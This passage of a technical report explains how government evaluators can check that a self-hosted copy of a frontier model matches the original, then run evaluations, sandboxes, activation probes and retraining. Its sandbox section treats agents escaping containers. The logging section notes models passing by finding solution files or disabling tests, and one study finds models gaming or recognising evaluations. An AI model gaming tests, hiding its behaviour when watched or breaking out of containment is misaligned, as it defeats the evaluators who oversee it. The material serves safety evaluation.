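Moving a model to different chips makes errors more likely, but errors also occur when the type of chip stays the same. Hosting companies download the same open weights and often run them on the same engines and NVIDIA GPUs, yet their copies write different text, make different tool calls and get different scores. A government team with its own copy is in much the same position as a new host, so comparisons between hosts are the best public evidence of how often a copy goes wrong and by how much.

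### How much hosts differ

The first broad comparison used only the models' text output. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether a commercial host's answers could plausibly have come from Meta's original Llama weights. They collected answers to the same prompts from both sources and counted the positions where each pair of answers had the same token. If pairs from a single source match more often than mixed pairs, by more than chance would explain, the sources differ.

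The researchers first tried the test on copies they had altered on purpose. With 25 prompts and about ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each, the median detection rate was 77%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 combinations of host and model, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 did not match Meta's weights. Some were further from the original than a completely different model would have been. The true number of mismatches may be higher, since the test misses some alterations. A copy that doesn't match is not necessarily worse than the original, because it can write different text of the same quality.

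For agents, a more useful question is whether the model still uses its tools correctly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. One measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other is how well the host and the official API agree on when to call a tool:

*agreement = 2 × requests where both call a tool ÷ (host's calls + official API's calls)*

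The table shows some of the results from November 2025.

| Model | Host or engine | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 0905 | Moonshot's API | 1,274 | 100% | 84% (repeated runs) |
| | vLLM | 1,325 | 76% | at least 80% |
| | SGLang | 1,269 | 73% | at least 80% |
| | Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot's API | 1,958 | 100% | 76% (repeated runs) |
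| | vLLM | 2,128 | 87% | at least 73% |
| | Chutes | 3,657 | 83% | 68% |

Even repeated runs of Moonshot's own API agree only 76% to 84% of the time, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Nebius scored well below that, and its score implies that it made only about 485 of the official API's 1,274 calls. Chutes made nearly all the official calls, but also about 1,700 that the official API did not make.

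On most hosts, the model called tools at the right times, but many of the calls were malformed. With the standard version of vLLM, almost a quarter of K2 0905's calls were unusable. The weights were probably not the cause, since Moonshot AI advises hosts to add software that blocks tokens that would break the required format. A government team that installed a public engine that month and ran an agent evaluation would have seen worse tool use than Moonshot's customers did. The engine developers also used these results to find faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the official API's record.

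The most-studied model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. That month, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested each host by running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, 16 times and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's Bedrock service trailed the leading hosts by 6.3 points on GPQA and about 10 on AIME, though its scores later rose.

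Artificial Analysis now runs the official weights itself and reports each host's score as a percentage of this reference copy's. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the score combines 500 tool-calling tasks (run three times), 250 hard reasoning questions (ten times) and 25 questions about long documents (25 times). In its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, ten of 15 hosts are within 4% of the reference, but Together AI reaches only 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Bedrock is now the highest, at 104%. A result above 100% may be luck, because both measurements contain random error.

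Newer and much larger models do better on this index. Eleven hosts of Kimi K3 score between 95% and 101% on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API* page, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports somewhat conflicting results. The research group ran GPQA-Diamond four times per host on five open-weight models and found that hosts differed on every model and served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosts may have improved since then, and Moonshot, for example, now lets them test models before release. Epoch AI also counted refused requests as wrong answers, so part of the variation it found reflects overloaded servers, which a team with its own machines can avoid.

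The most detailed study from 2026 combines a text test with two benchmarks. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared DeepSeek's API for V4 Flash with six other hosts. They wrote 12 prompts that ask the model to choose a digit at random, sent each one 50 times to every host, and compared the results with the probabilities that DeepSeek's API reports. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

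*divergence = sum over the options of q × ln(q ÷ p)*

Here *p* is an option's probability in the reference and *q* is its probability at the host. Identical behaviour scores zero. DeepSeek's API scored about zero against its own probabilities, while the other hosts scored from 0.12 to 0.57. If the reference splits evenly between two options, a host that picks one of them 74% of the time scores 0.12, and one that picks it 97% of the time scores 0.57. Rounding errors are unlikely to shift probabilities that much. A different template or default setting is a more likely cause, although the test cannot identify the cause.

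These differences hardly mattered on GPQA-Diamond, where all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the scores ranged from 37.1% to 59.6%, and DeepSeek's own API got 53.9%. The host with the largest divergence scored 50.6%, and two hosts beat DeepSeek. With only 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the gaps could be chance. DigitalOcean's result, the lowest, probably isn't due to chance, but 47 of its 56 failures were time-outs, so slow serving may have lowered its score more than any change in what the model wrote.

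### Where the differences come from

It is easy to use the wrong chat template, since an engine may come with an outdated one. Other details are more obscure. Kimi K2, for example, requires the label of every earlier tool call to contain the word "functions", the tool's name and a number, in a fixed pattern. Moonshot AI's API rewrites users' labels into this pattern before the model reads them. If a server skips this step, the model may copy a badly formed label, and the engine then can't read its next call. A team that received only the weights and the template would have no reason to suspect this step exists.

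Dropped reasoning text is a related problem. Some models write out their reasoning before each tool call and need it again at the next step. Many programs discard it because users rarely want it, so the model has to continue without the reasons for its earlier actions. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one, according to Epoch AI. The most likely reason is that the standard interface does not return the reasoning. Settings can also get lost. In Epoch AI's tests, one host never received the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

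Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from the probabilities. A low temperature makes it choose the most likely token almost every time, while a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A top-p of 0.95 removes the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability. Moonshot recommends a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 for K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company traced many user complaints about poor benchmark results to wrong sampling settings, and that its API now enforces the right ones.

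Truncation is easier to detect. If a host limits the length of an answer, the model may reach the limit before it finishes reasoning, and the scoring program records a wrong answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, which several hosts did not offer. Some hosts also cut answers off below the limit they advertised. Artificial Analysis found that the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning questions. The lowest-scoring hosts produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference, so average answer length is a quick check for this fault. A host can also shorten the input, so that the model does not receive part of a long document or of an agent's earlier work.

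Quantisation adds a small rounding error to every weight or cache entry. The errors can accumulate over a long answer, so Moonshot AI tests for them with mathematics problems that allow up to 98,304 tokens of output. The largest gaps that Artificial Analysis has explained come from output limits and tool-call handling, rather than the secret quantisation that hosts are often accused of. A government team can fix both by changing settings once it knows about them.

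Faulty kernels cause the least predictable errors. The TensorRT-LLM fault in DeepSeek V4 Pro corrupted text so badly that anyone would notice. Other faults, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude for almost two weeks, appear only with certain batch sizes, text lengths or chips, so a few short test questions would probably miss them.

The last cause, batch size, affects even a perfect copy. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Kernels divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The same prompt can therefore produce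 slightly different token scores from one minute to the next.

Differences in the order of addition usually don't change the output, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one ranks first. The answers then diverge, because each token depends on the earlier ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to the same engine 1,000 times, always choosing the likeliest token, and got 80 different answers. Special kernels that add in a fixed order can remove most of this variation on a given type of chip. There is little reason to expect such random differences to lower the model's average score. They mainly make verification harder, because a team can't simply check that its copy's answers match the original's word for word.

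### Checking a copy against the original

Only the template and tokenizer can be tested for an exact match, because they involve no rounding. The developer can supply the token IDs for a few dozen conversations, including some with tool results and earlier reasoning, and the team's software must reproduce every one. This test takes minutes and would catch most template errors and dropped reasoning.

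The next check compares token probabilities on fixed text. The developer runs some documents through its system and records the 20 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. The team then runs the same documents through its copy. Because the copy processes fixed text instead of generating its own, a small difference at one position doesn't change the input at later positions. Records for a million tokens take up about 160 MB, and two B200 nodes could process that many tokens in a few minutes, judging by Umans' speeds for Kimi K3.

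The team then has to decide how much difference is acceptable. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far correct runs typically stray from an ideal calculation at full precision. *DiFR* collects results from several set-ups known to be correct and treats anything outside their range as suspect. For a handover, the simplest approach is for the developer to record the same documents twice, under different loads or on different chips. The gap between the two recordings shows how much variation is normal. This variation can be extremely small when one company controls all the software. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, reports that log probabilities in its training and serving systems agree to around one part in ten million.

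This check does not test decode, because reading text uses only prefill. To test decode, the team can use the same cache test as in a port, which compares the scores the copy gives a text while writing it with those it gives the same text while reading it. Running the test with full batches and very long texts should expose many cache and kernel faults.

The developer can also supply transcripts of complete answers. In many engines, the software picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can generate them again. Karvonen and colleagues use this to replay an answer. At each position they calculate:

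*gap = highest total in the copy − the copy's total for the recorded token*

The gap is zero if the copy would have picked the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in the reported tests. If two tokens were nearly tied and rounding reversed their order, the gap is tiny. A large gap, or many moderate ones, suggests a fault. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished four-bit copies from faithful ones almost perfectly. Unlike a comparison of probabilities alone, it also tests the sampling settings.

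The method works best when both sides use the same chips. For one mixture-of-experts model, normal differences between NVIDIA's A100 and H200 were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. This is another reason for a team to rent the type of chip the developer uses.

For agents, the team can replay recorded conversations up to a certain step and check whether the copy calls a tool where the original did. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a free version of Moonshot's test, includes the official answers, so users don't need access to Moonshot's API. A developer could supply a similar file of answers for a closed model.

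The final check is to reproduce a published benchmark score, which tests the whole setup at once. The team has to use the same prompts, settings and scoring program as the developer. Epoch AI found that most developers' reported GPQA scores closely match its own measurements, so they are usually a fair target. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 79.7% over eight runs on SGLang, against an official score of 79.9%. Moonshot's full set of checks for a Kimi model takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each.

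### How many answers a score needs

A benchmark score is a much blunter instrument than a comparison of probabilities. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is:

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

CAISI measured a score of 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so if the true score is 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4 points either way. A single run therefore can't reliably distinguish a faithful copy from one with a fault that lowers its true score to 87%.

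To get the margin down to one point, the team needs about 3,500 answers:

*n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,460*

At 10,000 tokens per answer, 3,500 answers take 35 million tokens, or about a day at 400 tokens per second. Even then, a fault that lowers the score by exactly one point would go unnoticed about half the time. Catching it four times out of five takes around 7,000 answers. If the developer's score also comes from a limited number of runs, its error adds to the team's, and each side would need about 7,000 answers for a one-point margin on the difference between the two scores.

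These answers don't all have to come from different questions. The number of questions matters for measuring how good a model is at science in general, but to check a copy, the team only needs to compare both versions on the same questions, so it can run GPQA-Diamond 18 times. This is more precise than the formula suggests, because many questions are so easy or so hard for the model that the result never changes. Suppose the model always gets 160 questions right and two wrong, and has an even chance on the other 36. Its average is still 90%, but the standard error of one run falls from 2.1 points to 1.5.

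Some of the host comparisons are weak evidence about small faults. Epoch AI's four runs per host give a margin of 2 or 3 points for each score, which is precise enough to expose a host that cuts answers short but not to rank the better hosts. The text tests are far more sensitive for their cost. With 600 one-token requests per host, which would cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices, Wu and colleagues found differences that 198 science questions did not reveal.

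A good score on a question set is also weak evidence that a copy will work as an agent. If one tool call in 100 fails, GPQA-Diamond will not show it, because the questions don't require tools. In an agent run with 100 calls, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The model can often recover and try again, but that takes extra steps and time. A team that plans to run agents should therefore include tool calls and long transcripts in its checks, even if the copy matches the developer's GPQA-Diamond score.

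### When there is nothing to compare with

All audits that compare a host with the original model need a trusted reference. Gao and colleagues used Meta's weights, and Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) still depends on repeated queries to a trusted copy. This is rarely a problem for an open-weight model, which usually has an official API, published scores and several other hosts. For an unreleased closed model, the developer may be the only source of a reference.

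Suppose a government receives a frontier model's weights, runs the model on a set of hacking tasks, and it scores 40%. On the developer's own servers, it might have scored 40% or 55%. If the text is fluent and the software reports no errors, the evaluators cannot tell whether the model is weak or badly served. Repeating the tasks would not help, because it would only give a more precise score for the faulty copy.

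Serving faults nearly always make a model look less capable, because they cut answers short, break tool calls and discard reasoning. If an unverified copy completes a dangerous task, evaluators can be fairly confident that the original could too, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the original could not. This is a problem for safety evaluations, because people would be reassured by a low score.

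Evaluators of open-weight models already face a mild version of this problem. *How far behind are open models?* notes that people with private benchmarks may use third-party hosts to keep their questions from the developer, and that poor serving by those hosts may exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. A government with secret test questions has the same reason to avoid the developer's API, but it can still send other prompts there. If it had a few weeks of API access alongside the weights, with token probabilities enabled, its team could keep the secret questions on its own machines and use new prompts to compare its copy with the developer's whenever a result looked odd.

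## Software for evaluations, activations and retraining

Even a faithful copy of a model needs additional software before anyone can study it. Agent tests need an evaluation harness and somewhere safe to run the model's commands. Studying a model's internals requires a way to get activations out of the serving engine, and retraining requires a second system because serving engines cannot calculate gradients. Free software covers most of what evaluations need for almost any model. For extracting activations and retraining, much depends on how closely the model resembles ones the tools already support.

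### Running evaluations

Few government teams need to write their own evaluation harness. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, the harness it uses for many of its own tests, as open-source software. An Inspect task combines a set of problems, a procedure for working on them and a scoring rule. In an agent task, Inspect sends the problem to the model, receives a command, runs it, adds the output to the transcript and prompts the model again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of tokens. Inspect then scores the answer or checks the state of the machine the agent was working on.

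Inspect has a built-in connection to vLLM, so a team with a working server can start testing almost immediately. Its companion library, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 evaluations. Most are public benchmarks, which are good for checking a copy of the model against published scores but less useful for finding dangerous abilities, since the model may have seen the questions in training. A team still has to write private tests or get them from a partner.

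Other evaluators' choices suggest that Inspect saves a lot of work. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research dropped its own framework, saying that Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another evaluation group, also relies on Inspect but built its own cloud platform on top to run larger evaluations, so a large evaluation needs more than the harness.

AISI released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026 to cover the rest. The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers and links to open-source code where it exists. The last column of the table shows how each layer applies to a team with its own copy of a model.

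| Layer | What it covers | With the team's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Reproducible tests, including agent tasks | Connect Inspect to the team's server |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the work | Run the agent's commands on separate machines |
| Connect | A gateway between researchers and model providers, for audits and cost control | Record requests and share out GPU time |
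| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing | Much the same as for any research group |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale inference for hosting and researching the largest open-weight models | Most of the work in the preceding sections |

Scale is the software layer that matters most for a handover, and it concerns open-weight models. For a closed model, a team would need a working inference engine before it could follow hosting steps like those in Isambard's tutorial.

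A shared service can also save researchers from repeating the set-up. ALCF, the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, keeps models available for its users. In one evaluation with more than 50,000 requests to 15 models, researchers using the service finished about 40% sooner than when they deployed the models by hand. A team with only one model would save less time but would still benefit from having one group run the server while others write tests.

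### Sandboxes for agents

An agent under test runs commands that nobody has reviewed. The developer's weights may be the most valuable files on the testing team's network, so the agent must not be able to reach them. The usual solution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without access to other systems.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes how Inspect keeps the model and its tools apart. The model runs on the GPU servers, its commands run in the sandbox, and Inspect passes text between the two from outside. The sandbox needs no connection to the GPUs. AISI acknowledges that an agent could still use its output to attack Inspect's own code.

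The toolkit supports three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs containers, which start quickly but share the host's operating system. The Kubernetes plugin starts and stops containers across a cluster as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin creates virtual machines, each with its own operating system. These are slower than containers but harder to escape. Under AISI's protocol, evaluators set three restrictions separately: which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox protects its host, and which networks the agent can reach. A hacking test might allow every tool but use a virtual machine with no internet connection.

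AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt these tools, so a new government team would not be the first to use them, but it should still test its own set-up. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers. A team that receives a model stronger than any it has tested should probably start with virtual machines and run this benchmark before relying on weaker isolation.

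Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, which are easy to overlook when budgeting for GPUs. Suppose 60 agents work at once and each needs four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Together they need 240 cores and about 1 TB of memory, which a few ordinary servers can supply. If each agent instead attacks its own simulated network of 20 such machines, the total rises to 4,800 cores, which would take dozens of servers. A large hacking evaluation could therefore need more machines for its sandboxes than for the model.

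### Logs and test runs

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* guidance recommends keeping all of a model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with the model version, the exact version of the evaluation code and every setting. A team with its own copy of the model should also record the engine version, the command that started the server and the checksums of the weights. Otherwise it may not be able to tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from a software update.

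The Network also advises starting with small runs and keeping the final test problems separate. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five problems for exploration and splitting the rest so that 70% to 80% of the set is for tuning prompts and settings and 20% to 30% is for the reported score. Evaluators still need to read transcripts because a model can score highly by finding a solution file left in the sandbox or by disabling a test it would have failed.

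The guidance warns that poor serving is a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves. It recommends comparing some results with the developer's published scores, which is a less precise check than comparing token probabilities.

Complete text logs take little space. At about four bytes per token, 500 agent transcripts of 500,000 tokens each take up only 1 GB. Saving them also lets researchers postpone some of the work on activations, because running a transcript through the model again in prefill produces almost the same activations as the original run. Researchers can run agents at full speed, pick out the interesting transcripts later and collect activations only for those. They have to save the exact token IDs, including those for any hidden reasoning, because a small change in the text changes every activation after it.

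### Why activations are hard to collect

In a small model on one GPU, reading activations takes a few lines of code. A researcher attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer, and saves the values that pass through. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why this doesn't work in a fast serving engine. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, had to deal with four of the engine's optimisations:

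- **Mixed batches.** The engine joins tokens from many requests into one long list. A hook receives the whole list, so the software has to work out which activations belong to which text.
- **Split prompts.** The engine processes long prompts in pieces. If each piece has 8,192 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens arrives in 13 parts, possibly mixed with parts of other texts.
- **Sharded tensors.** With tensor parallelism, each chip calculates only part of a result. A hook placed before the chips combine their results captures an incomplete value. A hook placed afterwards captures the complete value, but every chip has a copy of it.
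- **Recorded execution graphs.** Ordinary hook code runs when the engine records a sequence of GPU operations, but not when it replays the sequence.

When prefix caching is on, the engine produces no activations for tokens whose stored results it reuses. Researchers have to turn the feature off or save the activations the first time the engine processes the text.

Slow research software avoids most of these difficulties and is good enough for a few hundred prompts. But Goodfire used far more data to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire used 3 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Processing them at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year.

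### Goodfire's pipeline

Goodfire modified SGLang as little as it could. It collected activations from one layer, just after the chips had combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the pieces. It ran only prefill, on existing text, so it could do without recorded graphs, which mainly speed up decode.

The remaining problem was moving the data off the GPU without stopping the model. Goodfire's pipeline works in three stages:

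1. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a reserved part of its own memory, which takes very little time, and adds a short note of which texts they came from to a queue.
2. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the copy to finish, then moves the data into the server's ordinary memory while the GPU continues with the next batch.
3. Another thread separates the batch into individual texts, works out the position of each token, compresses the values and writes them to disk.

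With this pipeline, a node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes would finish the 3 billion tokens in six hours, compared with about a week for a simpler method on the same hardware. The compressed activations from one of the model's 61 layers took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token, so each node had to write about 150 MB per second, which an ordinary disk system can manage. Saving all 61 layers would take about 2,000 TB and require each node to write more than 9 GB per second, so storage would probably become the bottleneck.

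A government evaluation would usually need far less. At Goodfire's speed, one node could collect a layer's activations for the 500 long transcripts above in about five hours, and they would take up less than 3 TB. But a new model would need its own sparse autoencoder, because one trained on another model's activations wouldn't work on it, and training one would take billions of tokens.

Goodfire also used the modified engine for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. This allowed Goodfire to strengthen or weaken features as Kimi generated its reasoning. Evaluators could use steering to suppress a feature linked to recognising that the model is being tested, then check whether its behaviour changes.

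### Ready-made tools for activations

Teams no longer have to start from a modified engine. *vLLM-lens*, an add-on to vLLM by Alan Cooney that the UK government publishes on GitHub, can read and steer activations during normal serving. It tracks which tokens belong to which request, so one batch can combine ordinary questions with requests for activations. Because all the chips in a tensor-parallel group hold the same values after they combine their results, it saves them from only one chip. Inspect can use it directly, so a team can score a model's answers and examine its activations in the same evaluation.

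The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on a single GPU by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, 11 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four.

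Multi-node support matters more for the largest models. In another test, the developers ran three lie-detection probes, small classifiers that look for activation patterns associated with lying, on 371 examples. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four nodes of four H100s each. DeepSeek V3.2 took under three and a half minutes, also on four nodes. Even Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, took about two minutes on two GPUs, so start-up and other fixed costs may account for a good part of these times.

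This is strong evidence that a small team can use existing probes on a very large open-weight model. Training good probes and interpreting the results take longer, and that work is specific to each model. A team also cannot assume that findings from a smaller model carry over to a larger one. Read and colleagues (2026) found signs that GLM-5 games evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognises them, but found neither behaviour in smaller models.

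vLLM-Lens gives up some flexibility for speed. It works with the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and updates. To look at anything else, researchers have to edit its source code. IBM's *vLLM.hook* can also read attention patterns, which show how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. vLLM has a built-in way to extract activations too, but IBM notes that it requires a small extra model and leaves less memory for the KV cache.

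Researchers who can't host a large model can use a shared copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. A researcher uses the nnsight library to specify which activations to read or change, and the facility runs the model and returns only the requested values. A government could not put a developer's confidential weights on a public service, but it could run the same kind of system internally. Several groups could then study one copy of the model, and only the operators would need access to the weights.

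### Memory for full retraining

With Adam, the standard optimiser, the 16 bytes per parameter that full retraining commonly takes are made up as follows:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, in 16 bits | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Gradient, in 16 bits | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| More precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 6.4 TB |
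| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 25.6 TB |

Training needs the precise copy because it changes weights by tiny amounts. If a weight of 1 should increase by 0.001, the usual 16-bit format rounds the result back to 1 and the change is lost. The precise copy accumulates such changes until they are large enough for the 16-bit format to represent. The two running averages together set the size of each weight's next change.

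An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so V4 Pro's 25.6 TB would take 182 of them, or 23 nodes, while inference takes one node. The system also has to keep the activations from the forward pass until it has used them to calculate the gradients, and on long texts the activations can take up a large part of the memory.

A published configuration for Kimi K2 Thinking supports the rule of 16 bytes per parameter. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) puts the minimum for full retraining at 256 A100s with 80 GB each, plus 32 more to generate text. By the rule, the model's 1.04 trillion parameters should take 16.6 TB of memory, and 256 A100s have 20.5 TB. That leaves about 15 GB per chip for activations and working space, which is reasonable for the short texts of about 4,000 tokens that Jiang assumes.

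Training software can reduce these requirements. If the two running averages use 16 bits each, the total falls to 12 bytes per parameter, or 137 H200s for V4 Pro. The software can also discard most activations and recalculate them when needed, or move some data to ordinary server memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how such methods reduced the memory for DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 GB per GPU to under 80 GB. These methods make the job possible on older chips, but recalculation and data transfers take extra time.

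### Low-rank adapters

Most evaluators can avoid full retraining. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one:

*output = W × input + B × (A × input)*

*W* is the original matrix. *A* reduces the input to a short list of numbers, whose length is the adapter's rank, and *B* expands that list again. One of V4 Pro's expert matrices has 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 22 million. An adapter of rank 32 adds 32 × (7,168 + 3,072) = 327,680 weights, about 1.5% as many as the matrix itself has.

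If every expert in V4 Pro gets its own adapter of that rank, the adapters have about 23 billion parameters and take 375 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The original weights take another 865 GB in their released format. The total of 1,240 GB is too much for one H200 node, but a B200 node would have almost 300 GB left for activations and working space. Lower ranks or adapters shared by several experts would take less memory.

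Gradients still have to pass back through the original weights, which requires multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix. Many four-bit kernels can't do this, so some teams keep a separate 16-bit copy of the model for training. For V4 Pro, that copy would take up 3.2 TB and remove much of the memory saving.

Retraining often takes little computation. An evaluator might remove a model's refusals by training it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. With recalculated activations, this takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3 quintillion operations in total for V4 Pro. Two H200 nodes running at a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed would finish in about 15 minutes, much less time than it would take to get the training system working.

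After training, the engine can keep one copy of the original model and apply the adapter only to some requests, so a team can compare the two versions on the same machines. Merging the adapter into the weights makes serving faster, but Jiang notes that it loses some precision.

### Retraining at trillion-parameter scale

Removing refusals may need only a training system and some example answers. Reinforcement learning, which evaluators might use to test how good a model can become at a task, also needs a serving engine. The engine generates attempts at the task, a program scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The engine then loads the new weights and starts again. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes a free system of this kind, which uses SGLang to generate text, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM to train and Ray to coordinate them.

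By 2026, several groups had retrained models of around a trillion parameters or more. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* describes training an adapter for Kimi K2 on 64 H800s, less than a quarter of the 288 GPUs Jiang estimated for full retraining. Prime Intellect, which develops open training software, used 28 H200 nodes to train GLM-5 on coding tasks. Each step took under five minutes and covered 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens.

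*Orbit*, a framework from SphereLab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses the smallest set-up. It keeps the original weights in their released low-precision format and trains 16-bit adapters on top. SphereLab has used it for reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with a single node of eight B200s, which is consistent with the memory calculation above.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Accelerators |
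|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 28 H200 nodes |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | Adapters | 64 H800s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04 trillion | Full retraining (estimated minimum) | 288 A100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Adapters | 8 B200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Adapters | 64 GB300s |

LMSYS gives the most detailed account. It describes training adapters for Kimi K3 with software that LMSYS released on the same day as the weights. Each GPU had 277 GiB of memory, which was too little to hold both the serving engine, which needed up to 225 GiB, and the training system, which needed about 155 GiB. The two systems therefore took turns, each releasing or moving whatever memory it could while the other worked. After each step, the training system sent the engine only the adapters, so the engine never had to reload the 2.8 trillion original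 weights.

Over the 12-hour run, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 out of 30 to 23. Part of this gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics, since the test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong. The run completed only 60 steps of 64 answers each, or one step every 12 minutes. Later software would probably be faster, but this first version was fast enough for a small experiment.

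Full retraining at this size is harder. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their company, Applied Compute, had to redesign parts of its training system to support this. Without memory-saving techniques, K3's weights, gradients and optimiser data would take 45 TB. A saved copy for resuming after a crash takes nearly as much, so storage can also become a bottleneck.

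### Errors that training can hide

The serving engine and the training system run different code, so rounding differences can send the same token to different experts, as they can when a model is ported. The training system then adjusts experts that were not used to generate the answer. Here too, one remedy is to record which experts the serving engine chose and reuse those choices in training.

The remedy can fail too. Jiang describes a version in which vLLM numbered all the model's layers while Megatron counted only those with experts, so the recorded choices went to the wrong layers. In another case, the load balancer had copied some experts to other chips, and vLLM recorded the numbers of the copies instead of the originals, so that, in Jiang's words, "training follows completely wrong experts".

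Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* shows that even adapter training can take considerable debugging. The company wanted to train GLM-5.2 to play Super Mario Bros., but the four-bit model did not at first fit in the available memory. The engineers also had to fix errors in how the software distributed the model, as well as unstable training.

For an evaluator, the most misleading error might be an adapter that trains correctly but never affects the model's answers. The team would conclude that retraining doesn't bring out a dangerous ability, when it had only tested the original model twice. LMSYS guards against this by choosing one answer at the start and having both the training and inference systems calculate its probability after every step. If the adapter is working, the two probabilities change together. A checksum can't detect this error because it only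 verifies that the files arrived intact. Any team that uses adapters should copy LMSYS's check, which takes little compute.

### What a closed architecture would add

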